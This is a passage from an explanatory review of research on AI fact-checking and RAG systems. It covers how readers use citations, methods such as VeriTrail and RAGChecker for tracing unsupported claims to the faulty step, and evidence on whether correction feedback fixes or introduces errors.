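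For the larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters because the models' judgments agreed moderately well with the students' (kappa of about 0.5). Justifications from more accurate models did not make those models' errors easier to catch. In one model family, training on preferences between responses made errors harder to catch. After reading the justification, raters who had accepted a wrong answer to a school-level maths problem corrected themselves 72% of the time when the answering model had not yet had this training and 60% of the time when it had.

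Rewriting the justifications in simpler language, in a more formal style or as numbered steps gave no consistent improvement. Adding hedges to the lowest-confidence answers didn't consistently help either, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong.

Adding new information helped. For maths, a model compared each answer with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements, which raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked every claim in the justification, which was then rewritten to include notes on which claims had problems. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086.

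The second method resembles a diagnostic that flags individual claims but shows no passages. Its success supports the idea that readers need information from outside the answer, not just clearer wording. But the raters in this test were all language models, and they may have improved just by following the flags of a more accurate model. People who did the same would catch only the errors that model flagged.

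### How often people open citations

Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened enough of the supporting information, so their results describe people who looked at it. Few people open sources outside experiments. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. People clicked a source cited in the AI Overview in only about 1% of their visits to search pages that had one. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per overview and collected the overviews in April 2025, after the searches in March. Many of the searches may also have been too unimportant for people to check the answers.

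People check more often in experiments, but still not often. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked at least one link for about 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked any. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which revealed the web address. By this generous standard, participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%.

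Ding and colleagues replaced some of the citations with random ones from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average trust score of 7.55 out of 10, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Glancing at the address may have been enough to show that a citation was irrelevant, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to look.

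*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a larger randomised experiment with a representative US sample, also found that links and citations increase trust in AI search results, even when those references are incorrect or invented. People who trusted the results more spent less time evaluating them.

People may look at the evidence more often if it is easy to reach and matters to their work. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Clicking a citation in an Asta report opens a card with the supporting excerpts. Users engaged more with these citations as they gained experience with the tool.

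These findings are a good reason to show the passage next to the claim instead of behind a link. They also suggest that a tool should remove or clearly mark any citation that fails its check, because most readers won't open it, but its presence may still make them trust the answer more.

### Showing how a passage supports a claim

Even a reader who sees the passage may not notice how far the claim departs from it. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes labelling the kind of support, not just whether it exists. For example, if a company report gives total revenue as $847.2 million, an AI answer might repeat that figure, round it to "over $847 million", or call it "revenue", which assumes that the reader means total revenue. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, the answer also depends on what counts as doing well. A checker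 could call all of these answers supported, though some need closer scrutiny than others.

Applied to the drug-trial report, the labels might look like this:

| Claim | Passage | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| "The trial enrolled 240 adults" | s1 | Direct quotation |
| "Two people taking the drug dropped out because they felt sick" | s3 | Paraphrase |
| "120 adults received the drug" | s1 and s4 | Deduction, assuming that the "participants" in s4 are the 240 adults in s1 |
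| "The drug can cause nausea" | s3 | Generalisation from two patients |

An ordinary program can confirm a direct quotation, so a reader could safely spend less time on the first claim. The last claim deserves the most attention, because two patients leaving with nausea doesn't prove that the drug caused it. Labels like these might also counter the effect of the highlights in the *HoT* experiment by directing attention to the step from the facts to the conclusion.

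Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested the idea on readers. They warn that too many categories would be hard to apply consistently, and that almost any inference depends on an unstated assumption. A model would have to assign most of the labels. A reader who trusts a wrong "paraphrase" label could overlook an error as easily as one who trusts a wrong "supported" verdict.

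## Tracing a false claim to the step that produced it

To stop a system from repeating a mistake, rather than just correct one answer, a developer has to find the part of the system that caused it. The passages used to judge a claim often show where the error came from, while SEVA's error types, such as a wrong number, describe only what is wrong with the claim.

### Is the source, the generator or the retriever at fault?

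Suppose a user asks a RAG system how many adults the drug trial enrolled. The correct answer is 240, but the system answers 200. The developer can work through four questions in order:

1. Do the passages in the generator's prompt support the false claim? If so, the source is wrong. For example, the system may have fetched an early draft of the report that gives the number as 200.
2. If not, do those passages contain the correct information? If so, the generator failed. For example, the prompt contained s1, which gives the number as 240.
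3. If not, is the correct information somewhere else in the document collection? If so, retrieval failed. For example, the system fetched s2 and s4 but not s1.
4. If the information is nowhere in the collection, the collection has a gap, as with the claim that the drug was approved in 2024. The generator should have replied that it didn't know.

A checker that reads the same passages as the generator can answer the first two questions. After a "not found" verdict, the developer has to search the whole collection to tell whether retrieval missed the evidence or the collection lacks it. Wrong sources are the hardest to notice, because the checker marks the claim as supported. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a company's written procedure still has a limit of $50,000, although a newer rule lowered it to $25,000.

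The procedure shows what information the generator had, but finding out what it used requires a removal test. The questions are about the prompt rather than the list of search results because an agent may not open the pages it finds. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put the page with the answer first in two agents' search results, and the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for one agent and 22.4 for the other, compared with putting in an irrelevant passage. They tested only about 25 questions per agent, but the effects are large. In a separate comparison, returning 20 search results instead of five brought in more of the right documents but barely changed accuracy.

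Often more than one part of the system is at fault. In the third case, the generator was also wrong to answer without evidence, which *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls an abstention failure. *RAGExplorer* (2026) assigns each wrong answer a single main cause and checks retrieval before generation. It treats retrieval as sufficient if the system fetched at least 70% of the needed evidence. If an answer needs four passages and the system fetches three, the tool would attribute the error to the generator, even if the missing passage was decisive.

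For agents that write their own search queries, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) also divides retrieval failures into two kinds. It attributes the failure to the search engine if the query was sensible but the search missed the passage, and to the agent's query otherwise.

### Sorting wrong claims by their support

In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured a similar division claim by claim. They had eight RAG systems answer 4,162 questions that had reference answers. A language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the reference answer and with every retrieved chunk. A claim counts as wrong if the reference answer doesn't support it, and a chunk counts as relevant if it supports any part of the reference answer.

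The table shows four of the systems. BM25 is the word-matching search described earlier, and E5-Mistral is a stronger search model that compares meanings. All figures are percentages of the claims in the answers.

| System | Wrong claims | Supported by a relevant chunk | Supported only by an irrelevant chunk | Supported by no chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and GPT-4 | 39.0% | 26.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
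| E5-Mistral and GPT-4 | 38.0% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| BM25 and Llama-3-70B | 40.9% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| E5-Mistral and Llama-3-70B | 39.4% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Across all eight systems, 78–92% of the wrong claims had support in a retrieved chunk. A checker that compares answers only with the retrieved text would pass all of them. Ru and colleagues attribute these errors to the generator repeating irrelevant or misleading text, but under the procedure above, some would be source faults. Others may not be errors, because a true detail missing from the reference answer counts as wrong, as in the benchmarks that Valjakka and colleagues examined. The figures therefore probably overstate the problem.

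The better search model reduced wrong claims that had no support but increased wrong claims that came from relevant chunks, so the overall share of wrong claims hardly changed. It did reduce missing information. With GPT-4 and E5-Mistral, the retrieved chunks contained 83.5% of the facts in the reference answers, and GPT-4 used 60.4% of those. Retrieval missed about 17% of the facts, and the generator left out about another 33%.

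Ru and colleagues validated their overall scores against human preferences between pairs of answers, and the correlation (0.62) was close to that between two annotators (0.70). They did not test whether people would assign individual errors to the same causes.

### VeriTrail: following a claim back through several texts

Many systems write in more than one step. To summarise a book, a model may summarise each chunk, then combine the summaries in groups until only one is left. Comparing the final summary with the book can show that a claim is unsupported, but not which step introduced it.

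Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, represent such a process as a graph. Every text is a node, whether it is a source chunk, an intermediate summary or the final output. An arrow leads from each text to any text that the model wrote from it. Each node also has a stage number, from 1 for the source to the highest number for the final output. VeriTrail extracts claims from the final output with Claimify and traces each one backwards:

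1. It starts with the texts from which the model wrote the final output. A program numbers their sentences, and a language model selects those that strongly imply that any part of the claim is true or false.
2. The model gives an interim verdict of "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
3. VeriTrail moves one step back. If the verdict was "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it checks only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. If the verdict was "not fully supported", it checks the inputs of every text from the last round, in case the model overlooked something.
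4. It stops when it has checked the relevant source text, or after q verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row. The user chooses q.

If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail looks for the last round in which the claim was still fully supported. It names the stage of the texts that supplied that round's evidence. If the first q verdicts were all "not fully supported", it names the final stage.

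Suppose a system summarises the drug-trial report in three stages. Stage 1 is the source, split into chunk A (s1 and s2) and chunk B (s3 and s4). In stage 2, a model writes a note on each chunk, and note B includes the sentence "Everyone completed the study." In stage 3, the model combines the notes into a summary that contains c3, "No participant left the study early".

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence selected | Interim verdict |
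|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes A and B (stage 2) | "Everyone completed the study", from note B | fully supported |
| 2 | Chunk B (stage 1) | s3 | not fully supported |

Note B supported the claim, but the chunk behind it did not, so VeriTrail identifies stage 2 as the source of the error. The developer should look at how the system writes notes, since the last step only repeated the claim from note B. Neither note contains any evidence on c4, the claim about the drug's approval. With q = 1, VeriTrail would stop after the first round and identify stage 3 as the source.

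### How well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets that keep all the intermediate texts. The first has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and the second has 560 claims from 20 answers based on 1,479 news articles. GraphRAG, the system that wrote the answers, extracts people, things and relationships from the articles, writes reports on groups of them, and answers questions from the reports. Its graphs contained about 114,000 texts on average.

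People labelled 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims as not fully supported. The news labels are less certain because the five annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The table compares VeriTrail with a search for the 15 most similar chunks, a version of MiniCheck, and a model that received the whole book or as many of the articles as would fit. VeriTrail and the chunk search both used GPT-4o.

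| Method | Macro-F1, books | Macro-F1, news | Unsupported claims caught, books / news | Flags that were right, books / news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 76.6 | 87% / 90% | 44% / 55% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 71% / 56% | 76% / 85% |
| Search for similar chunks | 69.6 | 75.1 | 70% / 58% | 40% / 66% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 62.2 | 72.1 | 60% / 43% | 30% / 75% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, long prompt | 60.7 | 62.9 | 18% / 29% | 68% / 61% |

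Increasing q makes VeriTrail miss more unsupported claims but raise fewer false alarms. VeriTrail beats the chunk search by a large margin on books and a small one on news. The long-prompt baselines are old, and a current model might do much better.

Tracing is not the main reason for the better detection on books. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced the model's choice of sentences with a similarity search, macro-F1 on a subset of the book claims fell from 69.2 to at most 61.5, below the 66.6 for a similarity search of the book without tracing. Tracing did help on news, where similarity search did better with it than without it.

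With GPT-4o and q = 3, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per book claim and $2.12 per news claim, compared with $1.65 and $2.41 for human annotation. The news answers had 28 claims on average, so tracing every claim in an average answer would cost about $59. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and q = 1, it would cost about $4.

### How reliable is the named stage?

Nobody has measured how often VeriTrail identifies the right stage. The human labels cover only whether the source supports a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson counted how often VeriTrail identified each stage for claims it had correctly flagged. For books, the stages were the middle summaries (47%), the final summary (32%) and the summaries of single chunks (20%). For news, the most common stage was GraphRAG's reports on groups (41%).

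These shares stayed similar when the model, the value of q or other settings changed. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since two versions could trace the same share of claims to stage 3 even if the claims themselves differed. All versions also use the same rule, so they could share its mistakes.

One such mistake can happen when the model overlooks a sentence. If it missed "Everyone completed the study" in note B, the first verdict on c3 would be "not fully supported". With q = 2, VeriTrail would then check both chunks, find s3, and reject the claim again. It never returns to note B, so it would attribute an error in the notes to the final summary.

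A correct claim can also look invented if the model misses a passage that supports it. In one news example, the model selected a line about Nike's falling clothing sales that didn't name the region, but missed the heading "North America" several lines above. VeriTrail then rejected a correct claim about North America.

Attributing an error to a single stage can also hide the contribution of earlier stages. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* blog post traces the claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries "contribute to sluggish retail auto sales in China". A text from the step before the final answer contained only the weaker claim that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales. A report from one step further back contained only the claim that battery problems influence the electric-car market in China. The post attributes the error to the final step, which dropped the "may". But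 judging by the selected sentences, the previous step had already introduced the link to slow sales, so a developer who fixed only the last prompt might still get a speculative claim.

*AgentHallu* (2026) found that models usually failed at a related task, identifying the step in an AI agent's log that was responsible for a hallucination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 41.1% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% for runs of up to five steps to 23.9% for runs of 11 or more. VeriTrail has the advantage of a record of which texts were used to produce each output, but it still needs the same kind of test.

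### Do passages help a model correct its answer?

A system can also pass the checker's findings back to the generator and ask for a correction. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a system that checks text while Llama-3.1-70B is writing it. When the system finds a false claim, it deletes the sentence and has the model write it again. They compared giving the model source passages from the fact-checker, a list of false claims to avoid, both, or neither.

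Passages worked better than the list. Models sometimes repeated a claim from the list and added a note that it was false. Rewriting without feedback, the condition closest to a bare flag, still helped slightly. But the differences were small. F1 scores for factual accuracy ranged from 72.2 to 74.8 depending on the feedback, compared with 72.5 for ordinary retrieval without checking. The test had only 50 prompts, and the models that checked the text also scored it.

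Other studies compare a bare flag with more detailed feedback that contains no source passages. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Llama-2-7B revised 450 of its own answers. Telling it only that an answer was hallucinated fixed 29 answers, and pointing out and explaining the suspicious words fixed 36. *HalluScope* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. After four rounds of feedback, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 77.6% when the feedback marked errors and gave general instructions, and to 81.2% when it gave the most detailed diagnosis.

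*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that feedback helped much less if it left out the correct answer or gave it only indirectly in a long explanation. A refuting passage such as s3 supplies the correct answer, but after a "not found" verdict the generator can only delete the claim or search again.

Leaving the old answer in the conversation may also make the new one less accurate. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron, an open model, passages containing the correct answer. Its accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence. Nothing in the conversation marked that answer as wrong, so the drop might be smaller with a correction prompt. Deleting the false sentence first, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the risk.

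### When correction creates errors

A wrong verdict can turn a correct claim into a false one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that it refuted. They ran the experiment three times with each of four search methods, then reviewed all 606 refuted verdicts from the first round of checking by hand:

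| What the review found | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Fewer than half of the verdicts identified a real error. Many verdicts concerned the same claim in different runs, so the 284 correct verdicts covered 59 distinct errors, of which the system fully corrected 38. The 235 mistaken verdicts covered 75 distinct claims, and the system turned 15 of those into errors. Of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers, the system's corrections had introduced 17.

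Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors in claims that the checker still refuted. A doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From that review, they estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 in the whole experiment (95% confidence interval of 95 to 963). The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the checker probably missed more errors than it caught.

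Having a second model check each flagged claim before it is rewritten would prevent some unjustified rewrites. When GPT-5.4 judged the 606 flagged claims from the same passages, it agreed that 383 were refuted, and 234 of those were real errors. Rewriting only those 383 claims would raise the share of justified rewrites from 47% to 61%, but would leave 50 of the 284 real errors uncorrected.
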